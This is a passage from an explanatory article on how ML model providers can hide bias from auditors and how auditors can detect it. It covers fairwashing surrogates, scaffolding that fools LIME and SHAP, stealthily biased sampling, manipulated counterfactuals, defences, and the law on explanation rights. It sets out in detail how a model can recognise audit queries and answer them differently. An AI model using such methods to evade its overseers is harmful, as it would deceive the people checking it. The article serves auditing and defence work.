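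Even the honest surrogate in the table understates the lender's unfairness, with a gap of 0.16 instead of 0.20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this is what happens when an imperfect surrogate has the same error rates in both groups. If T is the share of the model's approvals that it also approves, and F is the share of the model's refusals that it approves, then:

surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F) = 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16

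A surrogate's random mistakes push the two groups' approval rates closer together, so some apparent fairwashing happens by accident. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore state that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the original model is unfair. That claim goes further than their proof. Suppose the original model approves 30 people in one group and 20 in the other. If the surrogate wrongly approves two people and wrongly refuses two in each group, the totals stay at 30 and 20, so the surrogate shows the full gap despite its mistakes.

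The theorem is about eliminating fairwashing, not detecting it. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists the work under "Detection impossibility", although by the same theorem the two error rates are sufficient for a detector. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals et al., 2026) describes the work more accurately: a large difference in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but an imperfect surrogate will always show some divergence.

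The detector works better on some datasets than others. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested it on the Adult, COMPAS and bank marketing datasets. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence. On the bank marketing data, the average divergence hardly differed between mild and severe fairwashing. Even severely fairwashed surrogates there had a lower average divergence than mildly fairwashed ones on COMPAS, so an auditor can't use the same threshold for every dataset.

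A provider that knows about the detector can also look for the fairest surrogate that stays below the threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues tried this on COMPAS with an AdaBoost model whose gap was 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could escape detection with a surrogate that had no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show undetected was 0.107. They describe the detector as robust based on such results, but the provider still hid half of the unfairness at the stricter threshold. That threshold would probably also cause many false alarms, since even mildly fairwashed surrogates of that model had an average divergence of about 0.1.

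The detector also needs the model's decisions and each person's group. An auditor who has these can calculate the lender's gap of 0.20 without a surrogate. Shamsabadi and colleagues reply that a difference between the model's gap and the surrogate's doesn't prove fairwashing, because innocent design choices can also cause one. This matters for proving deceit, but not for finding out whether the lender treats residents worse.

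Deceit is hard to prove. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) that a surrogate depends heavily on the type and complexity the provider chooses. A lender could train 20 surrogates by ordinary methods, publish the fairest and truthfully say that it never told the software to hide anything.

Fairwashing with a surrogate is therefore most dangerous when the auditor sees the published rules but not the decisions, or sees the decisions but not who belongs to which group. Customers can supply some of the missing information by pooling their letters, as the suing group does, although people who complain may not be typical of all applicants. An auditor with access to the model can run LIME or SHAP on it instead of relying on the provider's summary, but a provider can build a model that makes those methods produce misleading explanations too.

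## Hiding bias from LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use describe people who could not exist. LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, so a copy of a loan applicant can have negative debt. SHAP replaces some of the applicant's features with values from other records. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a large house with the price of a small one.

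Their title refers to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced exhaust fumes during them. A provider can similarly build a model that discriminates when an input looks real but not when it looks like a query from an explanation tool.

### The scaffolding attack

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, introduced this attack and called it scaffolding. The provider combines a biased model f and an innocent model ψ into a single model e:

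e(x) = f(x), if x looks like real data

e(x) = ψ(x), otherwise

To tell the two kinds of input apart, the provider makes altered copies of real records, as LIME or SHAP would, and trains an ordinary classifier to separate the copies from the originals. Like false gradient maps, the attack works because the provider can choose how a model treats unrealistic inputs. It leaves decisions about real people unchanged, so it can't hide a gap in approval rates from an auditor who has those decisions.

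For the lender that secretly takes one point from residents of one neighbourhood, LIME without its complexity penalty gives the neighbourhood a weight of −1, the largest of the four weights. The lender now adds scaffolding, with the clean formula as ψ and a detector that recognises 95% of LIME's altered copies. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to a copy's features, the average answer for a copy z is:

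0.05 · f(z) + 0.95 · ψ(z)

LIME finds its weights by least squares, and mixing two models' answers in this way mixes their fitted weights in the same proportions. The expected weight on the neighbourhood is therefore:

0.05 · (−1) + 0.95 · 0 = −0.05

The weight on neighbourhood falls to 5% of its true value, which moves it from first place to last. The weights on income, years and debt stay at 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8 because both models share them. In practice, more of the bias would probably show, because a detector is most likely to miss the copies that closely resemble the applicant, and LIME counts those copies most heavily.

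SHAP is harder to fool completely, because its shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's actual score and the base value. If SHAP compares the refused resident, whose true score is −2.3, with an average applicant from elsewhere, who scores 0.9, the shares must add up to −3.2. Even a perfect detector has to treat the applicant's own record as real, and the score for that record includes the one-point penalty. All the mixtures of the two people get the clean score. The penalty therefore appears only when SHAP fills in the last of the four features. Each feature comes last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each receives a quarter of the penalty:

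| | Income | Years | Debt | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model without scaffolding | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Biased model with scaffolding | −0.75 | −1.15 | −1.05 | −0.25 |

The neighbourhood's share goes from being the largest to the smallest, but doesn't fall to zero. A model with more features can hide more of the penalty, since only a hundredth of it would remain with 100 features.

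### How well scaffolding worked

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets: the COMPAS criminal records, the German Credit data on 1,000 loan applicants, and Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 American communities. They made the biased models as extreme as possible by basing each on a single feature, which was race for COMPAS, the white share of the population for Communities and Crime, and gender for German Credit. The innocent models used one or two random features unrelated to race for COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and the size of the loan payments relative to income for German Credit. The detector was a random forest of 100 trees.

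The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in explanations of unseen records. The last column shows how often the scaffolded model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased model:

| Data | LIME, one innocent feature | SHAP, one innocent feature | SHAP, two innocent features | Same decisions as the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
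| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

In one COMPAS explanation, LIME's weight on race went from −0.42 to 0, and the random feature received a weight of the same size. The scaffolded models built to fool LIME also made the same decision as the biased model on every unseen record. To fool SHAP, the provider had to accept some decisions that differed from the biased model's. On Communities and Crime, this happened for a quarter of the real records, because the detector had misclassified them as altered.

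LIME still ranked the sensitive feature second or third about as often as any other feature, so an auditor would have had little reason to suspect that it alone had decided every case. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*. Race was in the top three in 43% of the COMPAS explanations, and gender in 47% of those for German Credit. Both datasets had nine features in that test, so a random ranking would put each feature in the top three 33% of the time. On Communities and Crime, with 100 features, the sensitive feature was in the top ten 9% of the time, about what chance would give.

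The attack depends on the quality of the detector. Slack and colleagues measured that quality with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of altered inputs that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. LIME kept ranking race first until the F1 score reached about 0.8, and then almost never did. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 but declined gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid the bias from it completely. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests on COMPAS with nearly identical results.

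The mixing formula helps to explain LIME's sudden failure. If the biased model gives race the same weight as the innocent model gives the random feature, race ranks first until the detector recognises half of the altered copies. It then loses first place in nearly every explanation at once. LIME's copies are also easier to recognise than SHAP's. When Carmichael and Scheirer rebuilt the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), the detector was right about 99% of the time for LIME and 71–85% for SHAP, averaged over real and altered inputs.

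The provider also has to guess which tool the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP only sometimes fooled LIME. The attack worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed how wide an area around the applicant LIME covered or how many reference records SHAP used.

Scaffolding requires real data to train the detector. Most providers have such data. For attackers who don't, *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) describes how to distort SHAP's results by shuffling the model's outputs. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) proposes smaller, random shuffles that are harder to notice.

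### Choosing the comparison data

A provider can also hide bias without changing the model, by choosing the people with whom SHAP compares an applicant. The idea comes from a simpler fraud described in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019), in which a hypothetical company publishes a sample of its decisions as proof of fairness.

The lender that approved 20 of 50 residents and 30 of 50 others could hide the gap in approval rates by publishing ten approvals and ten refusals from each group. Choosing those records carelessly would leave the sample with odd incomes or ages. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore fix the number of approvals and refusals from each group, then choose the records that keep the sample as close as possible to the full data. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution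 into the other.

In a simulated loan test with a gap of 0.20, selecting 200 of 1,000 records reduced the gap to below 0.10. An auditor with 200 independent records then tested whether the published incomes looked normal. With the best choice of approval rate, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the false alarm rate expected for an honest sample.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to SHAP. In its scenario, an auditor has found a gap between two groups' average scores, and the company replies that legitimate differences explain it. The auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features by comparing members of one group with members of the other. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample from each group.

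The company samples the first group honestly. For each person j in the second group, it calculates φⱼ, the share that the sensitive feature would receive in a comparison with that person alone. It then gives each person a probability ωⱼ of entering the sample, chosen to make this as small as possible:

|Σ ωⱼφⱼ| + λ · W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's scores for the biased sample and for the whole group, and λ is the weight the company gives to going unnoticed.

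This works because a feature's share can depend on the comparison person's other features. Suppose the lender changes its penalty so that residents lose half a point for every £10,000 they owe. The refused applicant owes £40,000 and loses two points. If the comparison person lives elsewhere and owes £30,000, the neighbourhood's share is the average of the penalty at the two debts, (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75 points. If that person owes £10,000, the share is only (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 points. Both comparison people can have the same score of 0.9, for example if each has five years in the job and the first earns £40,000 and the second £8,000. An auditor who checks only the scores would not notice that the lender had picked people with small debts and low incomes. With the original flat penalty, the share would be one point whoever the lender picked, so this attack needs a model whose bias varies with other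 features.

In 46 attacks on real datasets, with samples of 200 people, Laberge and colleagues cut the sensitive feature's share by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and the bank marketing data, and by about 50% on Adult and Communities and Crime. In one example from Adult, gender went from having the most negative share to ranking sixth. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the fraud. They compared the scores in the sample with the scores for everyone, because the auditor had only the scores for the full dataset. An auditor with independent figures on incomes and debts would have a better chance of detecting it.

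An honest-looking sample is especially dangerous because an auditor who runs the standard SHAP software on the supplied records will get the same reassuring numbers from the unaltered model.

### Counterfactuals that look equally easy

Auditors can also compare how much each group would have to change to get a better decision. If refused women need much larger changes than refused men, the model may be unfair even when the approval rates are equal. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that pass this test but still let one group get a better decision with small changes.

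Attackers can exploit the way common tools search for a counterfactual. The search starts at the applicant's record and takes small steps that bring the record closer to approval without moving it too far. It stops when no small step helps, even if there is another counterfactual that requires smaller changes. A slightly different starting point can therefore lead to a very different counterfactual.

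The provider trains the model together with a small change δ to the input x. In the first stage, the provider looks for a δ that brings refused members of the favoured group close to approval. In the second, it adjusts the model so that ordinary searches find changes of about the same size for both groups, while searches that start from x + δ find much smaller changes for the favoured group. In the paper's illustration, a man and a woman who have been refused a loan receive similar advice. When the lender changes the man's age by half a year, the same software finds him a much easier route to a loan.

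These are the average costs on Communities and Crime, where the favoured group consists of communities without a black majority. Cost is the total change across all features, each scaled by how much it usually varies:

| Search method | Cost for other group | Cost for favoured group | Favoured group with δ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× |
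| The same method, changing fewer features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× |
| Method guided by typical records | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× |

For the first method, the total size of δ was only 0.80. The manipulated models were 78–81% accurate, compared with 81% for an ordinary one. On German Credit, where the search could alter only seven features, the attack roughly halved the change men needed to get a favourable prediction.

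Unlike scaffolding, this attack gives true answers to the auditor's queries. A more thorough search would find the counterfactuals that require only small changes to the input. Slack and colleagues therefore call for methods that guarantee the best counterfactual, although exact counterfactuals are also what an attacker needs to copy a decision tree exactly.

They tried three simpler defences on Communities and Crime, training new manipulated models against them, so the attacker had a chance to adapt:

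- Adding random noise to the starting point cut the reduction from 20.1× to 1.2×, and the attacker's model was only 75% accurate. Starting from a completely random point was less effective, with a reduction of 4.3×.
- Letting the search change fewer of the 99 features made the attack progressively weaker, with little effect on accuracy.
- Using a model with a quarter of the parameters also weakened the attack, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

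Adding noise to the search is the most practical defence because an auditor can do it without the provider's cooperation. The attacker also has to know which search method the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues did not test whether a model built to fool one method would fool another.

### Making the altered inputs realistic

The obvious answer to scaffolding is to query the model with inputs that its detector can't distinguish from real ones. Saito and colleagues replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one invents records and the other learns to spot the inventions. They used the second network to discard unconvincing records. They then tested this version of LIME against two attackers, one who expected the ordinary noise and one who had full access to the new generator. The table shows how often each version ranked the sensitive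 feature first:

| Data | Ordinary LIME | Realistic LIME, unprepared attacker | Realistic LIME, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German Credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The defence became much less effective on German Credit once the attacker adapted. Even then, the sensitive feature was among the top ten of 100 features in 83% of explanations, which would be enough to make an auditor look closer, so the result is better than the last row suggests.

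Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also gave the attacker the same tools as the defender. They tested three data generators, and the best one built records from random decision trees, which capture relationships between features, such as a house's size and price. LIME became considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. The researchers suggest that generated records are easy to detect in Communities and Crime because many of its features are population shares that must add up to 100%, and generators easily break this rule. IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values, was already fairly robust without a generator.

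When their attackers used the innocent model only if the detector was very sure, the sensitive feature still came first often enough on COMPAS to alert an inspector. The main drawback is that realistic sampling considerably changed LIME's explanations of unmanipulated models, though it hardly changed SHAP's. The auditor also needs good data to train the generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

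Other remedies keep the altered inputs close to real data. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares an applicant mainly with similar people, and reports that scaffolding affects it less than it affects ordinary SHAP. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a method by Qiu and colleagues that accounts for how similar each altered input is to the real data.

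Conditional sampling goes further by replacing a feature that SHAP leaves out only with values that plausibly go with the applicant's other features. This removes the impossible applicants that scaffolding depends on. The attack by Laberge and colleagues does not cover conditional SHAP either, but they left that extension for future work, so conditional SHAP's resistance to a provider who adapts is unproven.

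Conditional sampling can also make a model appear to use a feature it ignores. Suppose a model scores applicants at 0.5 times their income and ignores sex. Women earn 3 on average, men earn 5, and the overall average is 4. A woman with an income of 3 scores 1.5, which is 0.5 below the average score of 2. Conditional SHAP attributes half of this difference to sex, because knowing only her sex lowers the expected score to 1.5. An auditor might want to know that sex and income are linked, but the link does not show that the model used her sex.

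### Detecting a scaffolded model

Carmichael and Scheirer left the altered inputs as they were and looked for signs that the model treats them differently. Their auditor collects real records and finds the 15 nearest neighbours of each input. The auditor then scores the model's decision on that input:

score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

Here d_same is the distance to neighbours who received the same decision, and d_other is the distance to those who received a different one. A refused applicant whose refused neighbours are at distance 1 and whose approved neighbours are at distance 3 gets a score of 0.75. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.25 and the refusal looks odd. Scaffolding produces many odd decisions among the altered inputs, because the unbiased model decides those cases while the biased model decided the neighbouring ones.

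The first tool, CAD-Detect, compares the scores for altered inputs with those for real ones. It detected all ten attacks, five on LIME and five on SHAP, without flagging any honest model. For SHAP, the largest difference for an honest model was 0.00 and the smallest for a scaffolded one was 0.12, a comfortable margin. For LIME, the corresponding figures were 0.11 and 0.12, so an auditor who had to set the threshold in advance could easily get it wrong.

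The second tool, CAD-Defend, discards altered inputs with odd decisions and draws new ones until it has enough for an explanation. On COMPAS, this brought race back to the top of the explanations. In one of the two LIME tests on Communities and Crime, it raised the sensitive feature to second place in more explanations, but not to first. *Crushing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on evading audits, still presents these two tools as the defense against scaffolding.

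Carmichael and Scheirer did not test their tools against a provider who adapts to them, though they mention one who uses scaffolding only occasionally, which would leave fewer odd decisions to find. Their biased models also used only race or gender. A real lender would more likely combine a modest penalty based on race or gender with legitimate criteria, so its biased and innocent models would agree on most applicants, and the difference would probably be harder to detect.

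LIME and SHAP fail at different levels of detector accuracy, and Chauhan and colleagues tried to use this difference by combining them. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, it identified race reliably until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which its performance declined more gradually than LIME's. However, they tested it against detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and they say a fair test would need a detector built to fool the combination. A provider could train a detector on both kinds of altered input, so the result is weak evidence that SHLIME is secure. Multiplication also loses information, because a feature that both methods score negatively gets a positive product.

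### Evidence from real companies

None of the papers on these attacks documents a company deliberately using one. Researchers built the biased models themselves, and Carmichael and Scheirer audit a fictional company called ACME. The COMPAS data are real, but Fukuchi and colleagues only imagined that the provider wanted to hide the bias in them. ProPublica had reported racial differences in the COMPAS scores after using Florida's open-records laws to obtain the full data instead of a sample chosen by the provider.

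The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a successful attack produces explanations that look ordinary to the auditor. Volkswagen's software shows that a large company will build a product to recognise a test when enough money depends on passing it.

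## What an auditor can conclude from an explanation

Several laws require companies to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. These laws don't prescribe LIME, SHAP or any other method, so the company usually decides what kind of explanation to give.

### What the law requires

The EU's GDPR has special rules for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 15, the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether a right to one existed.

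*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good, and it cited trade secrecy when it refused to tell her more. The Court ruled that she had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

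A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises that national law can't set a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A lender that fears copying may therefore be able to keep its formula from a customer, but not from the authority or court.

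The EU's AI Act goes further. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision that a company bases on the output of a high-risk AI system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This holds even if an employee makes the final decision. An online edition of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, lists the article as applying from 2 August 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), an amendment published in July 2026 left the Act's general application date unchanged.

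However, the same EU amendment postponed the rules that classify many systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment among the uses affected. Article 86 therefore formally applies, but it is doubtful whether a refused borrower can rely on it before that date in 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. The GDPR right doesn't depend on any of these dates.

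In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons, at least on request. These adverse-action notices can be very short. The official commentary on the Act's Regulation B states that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

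New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated tools that employers use to screen job candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most frequently selected group. For the lender that approves 40% of residents of one neighbourhood and 60% of other applicants, the same calculation would give a ratio of 0.67. This audit measures the disparity without any explanation of the model, but it doesn't show what caused the disparity.

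### Inventing a reason for every refusal

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't detect discrimination without insight into automated decisions, but a single explanation may not help them detect it either. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them their shoes are wrong.

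They divide an applicant's details x into legitimate features x_l and features x_d that the provider doesn't want to admit using. A model C is legitimate if changing the second group never changes its decision:

C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d′), for all values of x_l, x_d and x_d′

Le Merrer and Trédan hold the provider to a demanding standard. Its explanation must be true of the applicant and must logically lead to the decision. An applicant can check that the stated facts are correct and fit the refusal, but can't check whether the provider applies the same reason to everyone else. The provider exploits this in three steps:

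1. Decide the application with the discriminatory model C.
2. Find a legitimate model C′ that makes the same decision about this applicant.
3. Explain C′ and send that explanation with the decision.

A suitable C′ always exists. At the extreme, it could refuse only an applicant with exactly these details and approve everyone else. There are many less absurd choices, because half of all possible legitimate yes/no models refuse any given applicant. Each model that refuses the applicant can be paired with one that approves them by reversing all its answers. For a decision tree, the provider can remove every test of a forbidden feature and keep the branch that this applicant followed.

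This is easier than fairwashing with a published surrogate, because the provider can invent a new model for each applicant, and each model has to match only that applicant's decision.

### Two refusals that contradict each other

The trick fails when people compare their explanations. Suppose the lender still secretly takes one point from residents of one neighbourhood. It refuses a resident with average details, whose score is −0.1. To explain this, the lender invents a model that subtracts the extra point from everyone:

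s = 0.5·income + 0.3·years − 0.8·debt − 1.2

This gives the same score without using the neighbourhood. The lender then explains the refusal of someone from elsewhere with its ordinary formula, whose constant is −0.2. Both explanations give the highest debt that would have brought approval:

| | Resident | Applicant from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Years in the job | 5 | 5 |
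| Debt | £30,000 | £45,000 |
| Score | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Highest debt for approval | £28,750 | £41,250 |

Each limit is correct for the person who receives it, but no single rule based on income, years and debt can produce both. The resident already owes far less than the other applicant's limit. The £12,500 difference between the limits corresponds to 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 point, which is the size of the hidden penalty.

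Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if their legitimate features are identical but the decisions differ. In this example, a resident and an outsider who both owe £35,000 would form such a pair if they were given different limits. A model has an incoherent pair if and only if it uses forbidden features. Finding one therefore proves that the lender uses something it has not admitted, provided the comparison covers every legitimate feature. If the lender also considers repayment history, a difference in that history might explain the different limits.

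A cautious liar would leave out the limits and tell both applicants only that they had too much debt. These explanations don't contradict each other, and US law doesn't require more detail.

### How often a user could find such a pair

Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how rare these pairs are by training 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign-worker status as forbidden. For each of 50 people, they swapped in the forbidden details of the other 49 and counted how often the network's decision changed. If a share p of swaps changes the decision, and the tests are independent, a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair takes:

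n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

| Details swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs to test |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreign-worker status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but those are for a 99.9% chance. Either way, the task is hopeless for someone with one application and one refusal. A user who submits hundreds of invented profiles may also hit query limits or lose their account.

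Stronger discrimination is easier to find. Suppose the lender approves 60% of people from elsewhere but would approve only 40% of the same people if they lived in the neighbourhood. Changing the address then changes one decision in five, and 21 pairs are enough to find it. An auditor with access to the model could test them quickly. Customers would have to pool their results, as Le Merrer and Trédan suggest, citing researchers who used 43 Uber accounts to study the company's surge pricing.

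### The argument against explanations from an opponent

A stronger conclusion comes from Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They consider explanations of single decisions that software computes after a complex model has made them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The law wants explanations so that people can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. An explanation serves these aims only if it is correct.
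2. A complex model has no single correct explanation, because different methods make different but reasonable assumptions.
3. The provider chooses the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself.
4. When a refused applicant wants to contest the decision, the provider's interests conflict with the applicant's.
5. The provider can therefore pick whichever plausible explanation is hardest to contest, and nobody can show that another one is the truth.
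6. An examiner who can query the model to check its explanations can use the same queries to test its decisions, so the explanations are unnecessary.

Much of the evidence concerns how much explanations vary. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another, even when both models made the same decision about the person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations for the same patient and prediction. In another test, SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

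A provider can influence explanations through ordinary design choices. An examiner might find scaffolding in the source code, but would struggle to argue that the lender should have used a linear model instead of a random forest. Full access to the code and training data lets the examiner check that the lender ran SHAP properly, but doesn't settle whether SHAP was the right choice.

### Misleading people without altering the model

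Researchers call this variety of explanations the disagreement problem. Goethals and colleagues describe how a provider can exploit it without changing the model or its data. The provider can switch to another method, change the settings, or choose among the explanations that one method produces. It could also run LIME repeatedly until it likes the result. Each of these explanations is technically correct.

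For one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, eight versions of counterfactual software each found changes that would lead to approval. One changed only the applicant's bank account status, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A lender that wanted to avoid mentioning sex could give the applicant any of the other seven counterfactuals, and one that sold investments might prefer the one about investments. But the third counterfactual doesn't show that the model used sex, since some of its changes may have been unnecessary.

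US rules leave lenders some of this freedom. When a lender uses a scoring system, the commentary on Regulation B allows it to find the main reasons by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose the people who only just passed have an average income of £35,000, three years in the job and debts of £30,000. For the original refused applicant, the two comparisons give these shares:

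| Comparison group | Income | Years in the job | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.80 |
| Applicants who only just passed | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.80 |

One method gives a short time in the job as the main reason, and the other gives too much debt. An honest lender could send either notice, but so could a lender that had calculated both reasons and chosen the one less likely to cause a complaint.

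### How far the argument goes

An auditor can check the explanation a provider gives, even though, as Bordt and colleagues point out, the provider can choose among true explanations. The lender told the resident that a debt of £28,750 would have brought approval, and an auditor can test that claim with a single query to the model. The query wouldn't show that the resident could also have won approval by moving house, with no change in debt. An explanation can therefore be accurate about the change it describes and still mislead people about what mattered most.

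An auditor can check feature attributions in a similar way, by recomputing them, if the lender names its method, settings and comparison data. The auditor can also fix all three in advance so that the lender can't choose them. This protects against selective reporting, but not against scaffolding.

Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing. A developer looking for faults has no reason to prefer a heat map that makes the model look good, and a company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand how it works. An auditor might therefore learn more from explanations that developers computed while debugging than from those the company wrote for a complainant. Even a lender and a refused applicant share some interests, because a lender that wants more good customers gains from telling people truthfully how to qualify.

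The claim that explanations are redundant applies best to an examiner who can send unlimited queries. An applicant usually has only a letter, and may only be able to compare it with the decision and with other people's letters. A court hearing one person's case also needs to know why the lender refused that person, which a table of approval rates can't show.

A written explanation is also a record that can later be shown to be false. In the Austrian case, the customer was refused despite apparently good credit, which gave the national court reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet had told her. The Court of Justice of the European Union then held that the company had to explain any difference between the result it had given her and the one behind the refusal. The case shows that a single known decision can reveal that an explanation is false or incomplete, though it doesn't establish that the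 company meant to deceive anyone.

A provider is deterred from making false statements only if they have consequences. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can fine companies under its direct supervision for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to its requests. A specific explanation gives an authority more to disprove than a vague one, but details such as the debt limits that expose the hidden penalty would also help a rival copy the model. Giving those details to an authority in confidence avoids much of that risk.

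### Which claims need other evidence

For the lender, the value of an explanation depends on what the auditor wants to establish:

| Claim | What the lender's explanation contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Less debt would have brought this applicant approval | A precise change to test | One query |
| The lender's stated reason is false | A statement to disprove | A decision or another explanation that contradicts it |
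| The model uses the neighbourhood | Possibly an admission or a clue | Queries that change only the neighbourhood |
| The model does not use the neighbourhood | Almost nothing | Many such queries, or the model itself |
| The lender approves residents less often | Nothing | Decisions and each applicant's neighbourhood |
| The hidden penalty causes the gap | Possible causes to investigate | Decisions, applicants' other details and queries |

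If an explanation ranks the neighbourhood first, an auditor has good reason to investigate, because a lender has little motive to invent that result. But the neighbourhood's absence from an explanation is poor evidence of the lender's innocence. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that auditors can never use explanations computed after the fact to certify that a model applies the same criteria to different groups.

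Outcome data can also fail to reveal unequal treatment. If residents had less debt than other applicants, the two groups might have equal approval rates even though every resident still lost a point. An audit like New York's would then find a perfect ratio of 1. Popoola and Sheppard warn that a model can pass every standard test of fair outcomes while treating groups differently in its reasoning. An auditor could detect the lender's penalty by changing only the neighbourhood on a range of applications, as long as the model being tested is the one that decides real applications.

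## Audits designed for providers who may cheat

Queries can expose the lender's hidden penalty only if the lender answers them with its real model. Auditors usually announce themselves or use a special interface, so the lender can recognise their queries and answer them with its clean formula.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, reported by Reuters, involving Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams. It then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which cost less than checking advertisements systematically.

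### How many answers a provider has to falsify

Suppose the rules allow a gap of at most 0.10 between two groups' approval rates. The auditor submits 400 applications, 200 of them from the neighbourhood, and the lender's real model approves 40% of these and 60% of the rest. The real gap is therefore 0.20, which exceeds the limit by 0.10. As with a fairwashed surrogate, the minimum number of false answers the lender needs to pass is the excess gap times the size of the smaller group, here 0.10 · 200 = 20.

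That makes 5% of the answers false. If the auditor can compare 60 randomly chosen answers with the lender's true decisions, the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

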